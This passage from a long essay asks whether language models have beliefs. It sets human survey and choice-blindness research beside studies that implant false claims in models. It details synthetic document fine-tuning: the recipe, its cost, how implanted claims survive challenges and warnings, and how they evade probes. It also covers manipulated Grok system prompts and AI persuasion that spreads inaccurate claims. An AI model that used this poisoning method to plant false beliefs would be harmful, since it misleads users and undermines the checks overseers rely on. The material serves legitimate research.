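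Converse had some reason to think that people either held a fixed opinion or answered at random. People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third about as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better predictor. A mixture of people who never change and people who answer at random would produce exactly this pattern. This model fit almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private companies should provide things like housing and electric power, on which Converse estimated that fewer than one in five people had a real opinion. Political scientists came to call the random answers "non-attitudes".

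One reply is that people's answers vary because the questions are flawed. People may hold steady views but misread a vague question, or be unsure which of two answers is closer to what they think. Suppose each answer reflects a fixed attitude plus a random error. If the errors are independent and have the same variance, averaging *k* answers divides the error variance by *k*, so the average reflects the attitude more accurately. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) combined many questions on the same broad policy area in this way. They found that the combined scores were much more stable than single answers, and concluded that most citizens have stable views on such areas.

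*Measurement error when surveying issue positions* estimates that random error accounts for 23% of the variation in answers to single survey questions. Averaging several answers reduces this error but can't show where it came from, because averaging also smooths out answers that someone makes up anew each time.

To separate the two explanations, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, looked at whether people knew where politicians stood. Their first example was a survey that asked 475 Americans in 1972 and again in 1976 about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minority groups. Combining the four questions raised the average correlation between people's views in the two years from 0.43 to 0.61, much as Ansolabehere and colleagues would expect. (A correlation of 1 would mean that people's positions relative to one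 another stayed the same, and 0 that their earlier answers did not help predict their later ones.) But even with the answers combined, the correlation was only 0.36 among people who placed the presidential candidates correctly on none of the four issues, compared with 0.88 among those who placed them correctly on all four.

If unclear questions were the main cause of unstable answers, both groups should have given unstable answers. Freeder and colleagues found similar differences in other American and British surveys and concluded that only about 20–40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. General political knowledge mattered much less than knowing which positions each side held. This may be why earlier researchers, who had mostly measured general knowledge, disagreed.

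Stable answers also need explaining. Freeder and colleagues take no position on whether people learn where the parties stand because they care about an issue, or adopt their own party's position once they learn what it is. But they find that knowing the parties' positions is associated with stable views mainly among people who agree with their party. Someone who copies a party's line on health insurance will give the same answer for years, as long as the party doesn't change it. That answer would pass a test of persistence even though the party had, in effect, set it.

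Pollsters can also change the answers within a single survey by rewording or reordering the questions. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 54% of Americans said yes when asked whether the government should forbid public speeches against democracy, but 75% said no when asked whether it should allow them. Both answers mean the same thing, though "forbid" sounds harsher. In 1948, 36% of Americans said that communist reporters from abroad should be free to work in the United States. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers asked beforehand whether American reporters should be free to work in the Soviet Union.

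The effect of question order may also show people reasoning, even though it looks like evidence of flimsy opinions. After claiming a freedom for their own side's reporters, they could hardly refuse it to the other side's, because the earlier question had reminded them of the principle. The different responses to "forbid" and "not allow" are harder to justify.

### Defending the opposite answer

A survey can't easily show whether someone would stand by an answer if it were challenged. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes an experiment in a Swedish park that used a magic trick to test this. The researchers asked 160 people to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as government surveillance of email.

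The statements on the first page were on a slip lightly glued to the sheet. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. This exposed the same statements, with two of them reversed, next to the participant's original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that the government should be permitted to do so. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

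Participants let slightly more than half of the reversed answers stand, and 69% accepted at least one. Psychologists call this failure to notice a reversed answer "choice blindness". When participants did object, they generally thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Three people who didn't know the original ratings read transcripts of the participants' comments and agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

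People failed to defend strong views as well as lukewarm ones. The reversals they accepted moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points along the scale. They were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating was more extreme, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they missed it nearly a third of the time. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more often than anyone else. Politically active people seemed to notice more reversals on the current controversies, but not on the abstract principles.

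*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 113 voters before Sweden's 2010 election. Participants gave their views on twelve issues that divided the two main coalitions. An experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favored the opposing coalition and stuck it over their answers. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they were asked to explain. The experimenter then added up the score with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

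This affected how they said they would vote. On a 100-millimeter scale from certain support for one coalition to certain support for the other, they moved an average of 16 millimeters toward the side the false score favored. People whose answers the researchers had not altered moved less than 2. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the participants were willing to consider changing sides, against at most 10% in the opinion polls. That figure is rather generous, since it includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment and the 19% who went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. Only 10% switched sides. Among the people whose voting intention didn't move, about half said they were ignoring the score because of their ideology or how they had voted before.

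The effect on voting may also depend on the country or the election. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried the method in Argentina in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* and found no change in how people intended to vote. People were also less confident about the altered answers than about their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. So people may keep some of their original view even while defending the opposite one.

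Even so, defending a false answer can affect what people think later. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered people's answers to political questions and asked for their opinions again a week later. Their views had moved toward the altered answers, and considerably further if the researchers had asked them to argue for those answers rather than only confirm them. As with the firefighters, producing a reason seems to have helped a belief survive, although here the participants were explaining answers they had never given.

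One interpretation is that people partly infer what they think from what they have said. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests this explanation for a similar experiment in the United States, in which false feedback led voters to see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily. On this view, if a form in someone's own handwriting shows that they support surveillance, they look for the reasons they must have had. This can be reasonable, since the form is ordinarily good evidence of what they answered five minutes ago and few people expect a researcher to have altered it.

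People think their views are steadier than they are, perhaps partly because they misremember what they used to think. The Journalist's Resource describes experiments from 2017 in which students gave their opinion on whether spanking works and then read a text about it. Those who read a text against their own view moved toward the text's position. When the researchers asked them what they had thought at the start, they recalled a view closer to their new one than their original view was. If people do this often, they will rarely notice themselves changing their minds.

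These experiments don't show that people change their politics all the time, because in ordinary life nobody swaps their answers for false ones, and friends, newspapers and habits reinforce the views they already hold. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people's stated political views can be stable in everyday life and still be flexible once they start arguing. To predict whether a view will last, we may therefore need to know as much about a person's surroundings as about the person.

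### Going along with a group

Sometimes people say something false without having changed their minds. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people in groups to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People who did the task alone almost never got it wrong. But all but one person in each group worked for Asch, and on twelve of the eighteen rounds his helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants went along with them on about 37% of those rounds, though about a quarter never did.

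Asch interviewed the participants afterward to find out what they had believed. Some had known that the group was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out. Among those who often gave in, more said they had decided that their own eyes must be deceiving them, since everyone else agreed. Very few seem to have actually seen the wrong line as the right one. So one person could knowingly give a wrong answer to fit in, while another gave the same answer sincerely, though with doubts.

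When Asch let participants write their answers in private after hearing the group's, they went along with the group far less often. They also went along much less when just one other person gave the right answer. So most of the conformity occurred because disagreeing meant speaking aloud and alone. People do have beliefs about the lengths of lines, but these experiments show that what someone says under social pressure is poor evidence of what they believe. A researcher who wants better evidence has to remove the pressure and ask again.

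### Changing people's minds with evidence

If people were as stubborn as the experiments on perseverance suggest, arguing with them might even be counterproductive. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that when conservatives read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, they became more convinced that it did. This became known as the backfire effect, and many people thought partisans normally responded to facts this way.

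Correcting a false belief rarely makes people hold it more firmly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections with more than 10,000 people on 52 political topics, chosen because partisans would be expected to resist correction on them. *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, their 2019 paper, reports almost no sign of beliefs hardening in response. On average, people who read a correction moved toward the facts, even when it contradicted a politician from their own party. Their other attitudes changed less. In a related study by Wood, Porter, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, supporters of Donald Trump who read corrections of his claims became better informed but no less favorable to him.

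Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since believers often have an answer to every objection. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024), over 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. Most of them then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory, starting from the reasons that person had given. Others chatted with the model about something unrelated.

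Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and roughly a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The effect was just as large two months later. People also became somewhat less likely to believe other conspiracy theories and more willing to argue with people who held them, so the change had spread beyond the belief they had rated. In the few cases where someone had named a real conspiracy, the conversation didn't reduce their belief in it. This suggests that the model couldn't talk people out of just any belief, and that the quality of the evidence mattered. Still, most participants kept believing their theory to some extent, as we would expect if it was connected to many of their other beliefs.

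People are also easy to move on ordinary political questions, at least for a while. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. A model that combined the most persuasive methods moved people who initially disagreed with it by about 26 points on a 100-point scale. For the models included in a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, so these changes faded more than the changes in conspiracy beliefs did.

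Models persuaded people most when they packed their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People were responding to what looked like evidence, and they had little opportunity to check it during a short chat. Someone who can change their mind for good reasons can still be easy to mislead, because they have to rely on sources they can't fully verify.

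### Which human attitudes would fail a test of firmness?

Requiring a person to give the same answer two years later, and to defend it when someone reverses it, is a poor test of belief. Under this test, by the estimates of Freeder and colleagues, most Americans would have no beliefs about many of the policies they vote on. Many of the moral views people gave in the Swedish park would also fail. Some students' view about firefighters would come close to passing, because it survived the loss of all the evidence for it. The test therefore favors their view over a considered one that someone gives up after hearing a good argument.

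Converse reasonably concluded that some people had no real opinion on some of the issues they were asked about. If someone supports public housing in one interview, opposes it in the next and has never thought about it in between, attributing a belief about public housing to them explains nothing. This is consistent with most of the theories of belief. But Converse drew this conclusion one issue at a time, and nobody inferred from people's answers about housing that they had no beliefs at all. The same people had party loyalties that were far more stable than their policy opinions, and many of those who answered randomly about housing had firm views on something else.

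Choice blindness is a harder case, because the participants often seemed to care about the issues and could argue about them intelligently. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept that an attitude is real only if the person would notice its reversal, since that would mean half of Sweden had no articulated attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also doubt that the participants had "true" attitudes that the questionnaire failed to capture, given how convincingly they defended the altered answers.

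An unwelcome conclusion can still be true, and a determined sceptic could accept that half of Sweden had no settled view. Even then, "no settled view" would be a better description than "no beliefs". A participant might have believed both that surveillance catches criminals and that it threatens innocent people, without ever deciding which mattered more. Either answer on the form would then have reflected a real belief. The political scientist John Zaller explains unstable survey answers in much this way. He argues that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue, and that their answer depends on which of them come to mind when someone asks.

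If beliefs had to be firm, many human beliefs wouldn't count, so the argument from adjustability can't rest on firmness alone. A sceptic can still use instability as Converse did, to deny that a language model has a belief about a particular question when its answers vary for no reason. To establish that models have no beliefs at all, the sceptic would need to show that their answers vary this way on nearly every question.

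Sceptics can reasonably object that most of the unstable human attitudes in these studies concern remote policies or difficult moral questions. People are much steadier about where they live, what their job is and whether ovens get hot. The Llama model that Slocum and colleagues retrained gave up a fact about baking cakes, which is more like knowing that ovens get hot than having a view on public housing. Comparing that with a Swede's opinion of email surveillance would understate the difference between the model and people.

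## Does training on new data give a model a belief or only a new answer?

Llama's new answer about cakes might be as shallow as a date a student memorized for an exam. A student can write "1648" next to "Peace of Westphalia" without knowing who had been fighting. If the student has learned more than the date, other answers should change too, and the student should object when a classmate says the treaty ended Napoleon's wars. Researchers can test a retrained model in much the same way.

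### How to implant a false claim

The method that changed Llama's answer is called synthetic document fine-tuning. As Slocum and colleagues used it, it has four steps:

1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. They include supporting evidence and consequences, to settle questions that the bare claim would leave open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, would a year still last 365 days?
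2. A language model lists kinds of document that people in that world might write, such as textbooks and news articles, and suggests ideas for each kind. It then writes the documents, criticizes them and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mix 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the model on the mixture as in pretraining.

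Without the tag and the web pages, the retrained model tends to mention the claim unprompted. The false answer usually starts to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims need more. Writing all 40,000 documents costs about $80.

Slocum and colleagues compared this with AlphaEdit, a method that edits the weights directly and needs no documents. AlphaEdit treats part of one layer of the network as a lookup table that links a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, to whatever the model associates with it. The program finds a layer that seems to hold the link, then calculates a change to the weights that replaces 350°F with 450°F and disturbs other knowledge as little as possible. This suits a claim that fits into one short sentence. To insert a longer story, the researchers had to break it into single sentences and make a separate edit for each. Readers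 can't tell which amendment a sentence like "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" refers to, but adding the missing details blurs the link that the edit is meant to change.

They tried both methods, as well as a persuasive system prompt, on 24 false claims. They sorted the claims into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Number | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony fly at over 80 mph | Basic knowledge contradicts it |
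| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | It sounds plausible, but specialist knowledge contradicts it |
| Before the model's training text ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Some of the training text contradicts it |
| After the model's training text ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing contradicts it |

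The claim about cakes is in the egregious class because it involves more than the temperature. In the full version, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter.

### Does the model use the claim?

A belief should affect a person's other expectations. Someone who learns that astronomers found a new planet in 2025 should expect astronomy textbooks to change soon afterwards, to borrow an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They measured three parts of it: whether the model uses the claim in related contexts, whether the claim survives a challenge, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents things it learned in pretraining.

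To test whether the model would use the false claim, the researchers gave it practical tasks, such as making a web page with a cake recipe. They also asked about consequences of the claim without mentioning it, for example what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. Finally, they asked for Fermi estimates (rough calculations from guessed quantities), such as what a bakery spends each year on maintaining its equipment. That depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded unclear answers.

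Document training did well on these tests, and the retrained Llama used 450°F in its answers about bakeries. A model trained on the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Editing mostly failed, but its designers built it to change single associations, not whole stories. The failure may reflect that design more than any limit on whether editing a model's weights can produce a belief.

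The variety of the documents also mattered. When all 40,000 paraphrased a single description, the model gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as it did after training on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in practical tasks and estimates. So training sometimes gives a model only a new answer, as cramming can for a student, and two models that give the same answer can differ greatly in what else training changed.

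A model's use of a new claim doesn't settle whether it believes the claim, because a persuasive system prompt did about as well as document training on these tests, and a prompted model may only be pretending. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* makes this objection to an earlier set of four tests for implanted beliefs. Its author trained Llama on 10,000 documents about honey going bad, which rarely happens, and the model got moderate scores. An unmodified Llama that was told to pretend the claim was true scored 100% on all four tests.

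### Does the claim survive a challenge?

Someone who is only pretending should stop when asked what they really think. Slocum and colleagues therefore told models "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that stated the implanted claim and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns.

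On most claims, models trained on documents kept asserting the claim through all of this, while prompted models often gave in. In the Kansas case, voters had actually rejected the amendment. When told that it might have learned something false, the prompted Llama said that it had and gave the correct result. The retrained Llama repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and defended this throughout the debate.

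Training was less effective for the egregious claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When the researchers showed models the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, neither training nor prompting produced much support for the egregious claims. The retrained Llama has more than a memorized answer about cakes, since it reasons from 450°F. But it is doubtful that it believes the claim, because models tend to reject claims of this kind when they compare them with the truth.

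Resistance also depended on what the model had learned before. On most measures, the probability the original model gave to the false answer accounted for nearly 60% of the differences between claims in how well the training worked. The model's plausibility ratings for the claims predicted this less well. Maya's belief about her friend was harder to shift than her belief about her watch for a similar reason.

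Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers tested six of the claims, including the one about cakes, on Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it to examine its knowledge critically and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most a tenth of cases. In one case, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still concluded that 450°F was best. This could mean that the claims were deeply held, or just that nobody had trained the model to question its own assumptions.

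In the Kansas debate, Claude mostly objected that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law so quickly. That isn't evidence about who won, so a person who believed the false result could reasonably have held firm too. Evidence had more effect. When Slocum and colleagues inserted a web search result with a detailed account of the truth, the retrained models gave up the false claims much more often. But a detailed false account had a comparable effect on the original model, which had never learned the false claims. The implanted claims and the model's ordinary knowledge were therefore similarly vulnerable to a convincing document.

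These tests also answer part of the objection that the retrained model is only pretending. A model told to pretend did well on direct questions but badly once the researchers also told it to examine its own reasoning. When the researchers created situations in which acting on the false claim would cause real harm, the pretending model abandoned subtle claims and claims about recent events much more often than the retrained one did. This is probably the best behavioral evidence that document training does more than teach a role, since someone playing a role will usually drop it when continuing would cause real harm. But it is not conclusive. The researcher who ran the honey experiment had tried a similar test with a false claim about drinking bleach, and the result was hard to interpret. The same researcher also found that another model, R1, gave harmful answers within a scenario that R1 itself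 had described as fictional.

### Do probes show belief inside the model?

A probe might show whether the model takes a claim to be true even when its behavior is ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on 200 statements unrelated to the implanted claims, each of which put something in the right or wrong category, such as an airline among companies. They then applied the probe to pairs of true and false statements about the implanted claims, such as that cakes bake at 350°F and that they bake at 450°F. After document training, the probe usually classified the false statement as true and the true one as false, except for the most egregious claims.

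The same happened after prompting, although prompted models often dropped their claims when told to think for themselves. The probe's reading may have been correct at the time and changed later, or the probe may have detected something like "the answer that fits this conversation". To help settle this, researchers could test whether the model relies on what the probe reads, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires.

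The stricter test uses what Slocum and colleagues call an adversarial probe, which is trained on the implanted claims themselves. They used synthetic documents to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. If one consistent difference in the model's activity marked the implanted falsehoods, the probe had a good chance of finding it. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it failed on all the claims about events after the model's training text ended and on three of the five about events shortly before. Slocum and colleagues take a probe's success to suggest that the model still registers the claim as false, and its failure to suggest that the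 model really believes the claim.

A successful probe shows only that the model represents a claim differently from other claims, possibly for reasons unrelated to truth. Many people know that octopuses have three hearts and remember it as an odd fact. With good enough brain scans, a researcher might be able to distinguish that memory from their memory that dogs have four legs, but the difference wouldn't mean they doubted the fact about octopuses.

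Slocum and colleagues broke one adversarial probe down into simpler features and found that it relied partly on how conventional a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have picked up their tone. Tone doesn't explain some of the other features as easily. Some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, and some to hypothetical scenarios, such as what would happen if a pitcher threw a baseball at 90% of the speed of light. This fits the idea that a model holds some implanted claims more as Ana supposes that Elvis is alive than as Sam believes it. The true claims also came from synthetic documents, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing that kind of text. The results don't settle whether the model disbelieved the claims that the probe detected, but they suggest that it represented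 the most plausible implanted claims much like its other knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger, whose main aim was to train a model to accept any claim placed in its prompt, looked inside models in another way. Their tool translates a model's activity partway through its calculation into the words that activity makes more likely, and they counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In models trained on documents about one false claim, few of these words appeared for that claim, but they did appear for false claims the models hadn't been trained on. The training had therefore not simply switched off the models' ability to register falsehood, but it did make them worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. A person who picked up one false belief about cakes would not normally become less sure that Hogwarts is made up, so the method seems to change more than the intended belief.

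### Training that never states the belief

Synthetic documents repeat the claim many times, so a sceptic can suspect that the model has only learned to repeat it very flexibly. These documents are also mostly about facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also covers political attitudes. It reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations had a weaker effect on questions further in meaning from the training text, but still affected results on a task that measured gender bias.

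Wu and colleagues went further in October 2026 by training models on reactions that express a belief but rarely state it. They used three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites, drawn from the work of the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose theory underlies cognitive behavioral therapy. Beck held that people's core beliefs about themselves shape what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope. For each belief, Wu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each of ten models on about 340 immediate reactions to everyday situations. Every copy was trained on the same situations, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

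The researchers then described new situations and compared the probabilities that each model gave to six possible replies, one for each belief. Besides immediate reactions, the questions covered things like what the speaker would do, what they would remember and why they thought something had happened. Before training, the models chose any given belief about 17% of the time on average, as they would by chance. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31–41% of the time, depending on the model, even on kinds of question that the training had left out. For five of the six beliefs, the trained belief rose the most, whereas all three beliefs with the same tone should have risen equally if the models had learned only to sound gloomy or cheerful. The exception was "unlovable", where training raised the probability of replies expressing worthlessness even more. Clinicians who sorted the replies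 also tended to confuse these two beliefs.

Some unrelated behavior changed as Beck's theory predicts. Models trained to think themselves incapable answered "I don't know" more often. Models trained to think themselves worthless were less likely to say that they needed something, such as rest or fair treatment. They were 12–15 percentage points less likely to say this than models trained to think themselves worthy in four of the five sets of models that Wu and colleagues tested, and about 7 points less likely in the fifth.

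Other predictions failed. The belief of being unlovable had no clear effect of its own on behavior, and none of the beliefs made models more likely to go along with a user's wrong answer. Wu and colleagues expected models that thought themselves worthless to accept unfair deals more readily, but the models with positive beliefs did so more often. Beliefs were also expected to show up most strongly in the situations they concerned, such as work or exams for a belief of being incapable, but they didn't. Much of the change didn't depend on the situation. When the researchers subtracted each reply's probability after the neutral request "Say something" in one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell from about 23 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. So the training may partly have made the models more likely to say certain kinds of sentence in general.

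Wu and colleagues also stated the belief in the prompt, as a sentence or a short description of a character. This shifted the models' replies too, and reproduced the changes in behavior in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions involved Qwen3-8B and the belief of being incapable. These changes therefore don't depend on training, though only training produced them without anyone describing the belief. The specific effect of a trained belief also remained when the researchers controlled for how closely each reply resembled the text they had used, while the effect of a character description almost disappeared.

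The study is evidence against the idea that training can only teach a model to repeat what it has read. It is weaker evidence that the result is a belief in every sense. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses like the one Beck describes, and they didn't test whether contrary evidence would change it. People aren't very consistent by this standard either. Among 515 Chinese adults who answered a shorter version of the questions, the correlation between choosing a belief on one kind of question and choosing it on another was only 0.21.

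### Does it matter that the belief came from data?

People take many of their beliefs from parents, teachers and books, including their own date of birth. The fact that these attitudes came from a file of text therefore doesn't show, on its own, that they aren't beliefs.

Implanted claims and the rest of what a model has learned both come from text, so origin doesn't separate them either. Slocum and colleagues implanted true claims by the same procedure as false ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers have to check for an implanted belief in essentially the same way as for any other, and that whether the belief stays the same across contexts probably depends mostly on its content, not its origin. If coming from data disqualifies the claim about cakes as a belief, it also disqualifies Llama's answer that Paris is the capital of France.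 A sceptic who accepts this still needs to explain why learning from data rules out belief in a model but not in a child.

Developers can choose training data to produce a particular attitude in a model, but that doesn't by itself show that the attitude isn't a belief. They can do this with values as well as facts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they were supposed to follow. Two models that then received identical further training could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. Parents and religious schools also choose what children read with a result in mind, and a child who grows up in a cult has beliefs that the cult's leader selected. We may think that these beliefs are unjustified, or that the child never had a fair chance to form others. Those are serious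 complaints about how the child came to believe something, but they assume that the child does believe it.

Still, a believer who finds out about the designer has a reason to reconsider, like the person who learns that a hypnotist gave them their memories of Lisbon. But telling the retrained models that they had just learned something false reduced their support for the false claims only slightly, and a detailed description of synthetic document fine-tuning made no difference. This is partly excusable, because nobody told the models which claim was false, and a person who heard that one of their beliefs was planted could hardly give up all of them. People don't always do much better even when they know exactly which evidence was invented, as the students who read about firefighters showed.

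The sceptic has a better case on source credibility. People usually give a medical journal more weight than an anonymous leaflet. To test whether models do the same in training, Slocum and colleagues made several versions of their documents. One cited well-known people and institutions, another cited invented ones, and a third removed all names and signs of authority. The versions were about equally effective. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the implanted claims somewhat, but it also made the documents vaguer, so the loss of authority may not have been the cause. In every version, though, the documents agreed with one another, and a fairer test would have credible sources contradict less credible ones.

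Defenders of model belief have a harder time explaining what happened when researchers put a warning on every document. The warning said that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, and a longer version listed the errors. Neither had much effect except on egregious claims, although the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked. Another study, *Negation Neglect*, found the same problem with six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models accepted the claims even when the documents repeated the warning many times or presented themselves as fiction. Naming the real winner in the documents helped more, but the models still endorsed the false claims about 40% of the time.

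The kind of warning may matter. The blogger gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored the sentence "The document below is false", but believed the claims significantly less when the text named a well-known fiction author as its source or quoted a credible expert who denied them. One commenter on *Negation Neglect* thought that document training may be less likely to work on future models because the reasons it works are so surprising. But Slocum and colleagues found that it worked as well or better in the larger models they tested.

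People who read a warning like that would normally discount what followed, so models learn differently from people here. But although training produces the state despite the warning, that state may still respond to evidence, as a belief from a hypnotist can. On Helton's theory, what matters is whether someone can revise a state once they have it. A sceptic who appeals to how training works would have to argue that a belief must also begin as a response to evidence, which would exclude much of what children pick up before they can judge who is reliable.

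The way training presents a claim can also affect what a model learns from it. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false account was true. When they asked their questions without the instruction, the model no longer gave any of the false answers. The account was the same as in the documents, and the model also got it through training, but this time it learned to act a part. If we consider only whether an attitude came from data, we miss this difference.

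Nothing in the training checked the claim against the world, so a sceptic may still doubt that Llama believes it. A person who hears that cakes bake at 450°F can burn one and find out, while Llama can't bake. But people also believe things they can't check themselves. Most rely on others who read the treaties to know what happened in 1648. Llama's original answer of 350°F came in a similar way from people who had baked cakes and written down the recipe, whereas its new answer came from text about bakers invented by a program. That is a good reason to say that Llama once knew the right temperature and now doesn't. It doesn't show that Llama lacks a belief, because someone who learned to bake from a misprinted cookbook wouldn't know the right temperature either, but would still believe it was 450°F and set the oven to that.

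## Does a prompt change what a model takes to be true or only what it says?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any effect it has must come from how the model processes the prompt's text. A prompt can supply information, such as a page from a baking manual that gives a temperature of 450°F. It can tell the model how to speak, for instance as a baker who insists on 450°F. It can also ask the same question in another form, such as in French or as multiple choice.

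We would expect a believer to respond differently in each case. Someone who reads the manual may reasonably change their mind about cakes. Someone who agrees to play the baker has learned nothing about cakes and should keep their earlier beliefs. Asking the question in French adds no new evidence, so the answer should stay the same.

Real prompts often mix instructions with claims about the world. "Don't trust the newspapers" is an order, but it also implies that newspapers are unreliable, which, if true, would affect the answers to many other questions.

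### Grok's changing instructions

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly changed the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. To test the effect, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using xAI's system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. With the May 16 prompt, Grok wouldn't say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". By July 6, xAI had told it to be politically incorrect, and it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

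The new instructions moved Grok's answers in both directions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as finding that, by July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

xAI itself blamed the prompt for Grok's worst failures that year. In May, Grok spent several hours bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. The company's explanation, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes, was that someone had changed the prompt without authorization, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI said that an update had brought back some outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok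 team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, didn't appear in the prompt history the company had published. Outsiders therefore can't fully check its account.

The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. We would expect this if the prompt had changed what Grok said but not its stored knowledge. Similarly, a columnist may take a tougher line because an editor demands it, without changing their beliefs, and write differently again after changing jobs.

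But one of Grok's July instructions was not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media. A person who became convinced that newspapers mislead their readers would naturally revise many of their political beliefs. We can't tell from Grok's published answers whether the prompt changed how it weighed its sources or just specified which side to take. To find out, researchers have to challenge a model's answers or look at its internal activity.

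### Answering as Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did both with models playing people from the past. They gave Llama 3.3 detailed descriptions of fifteen characters, including each character's period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, and five were typical figures of their time. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. One that Darwin would probably have accepted is that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. Since all 240 statements are false, a probe that responds only to truth should give similar results for both groups, while one that follows the character's opinions should separate them.

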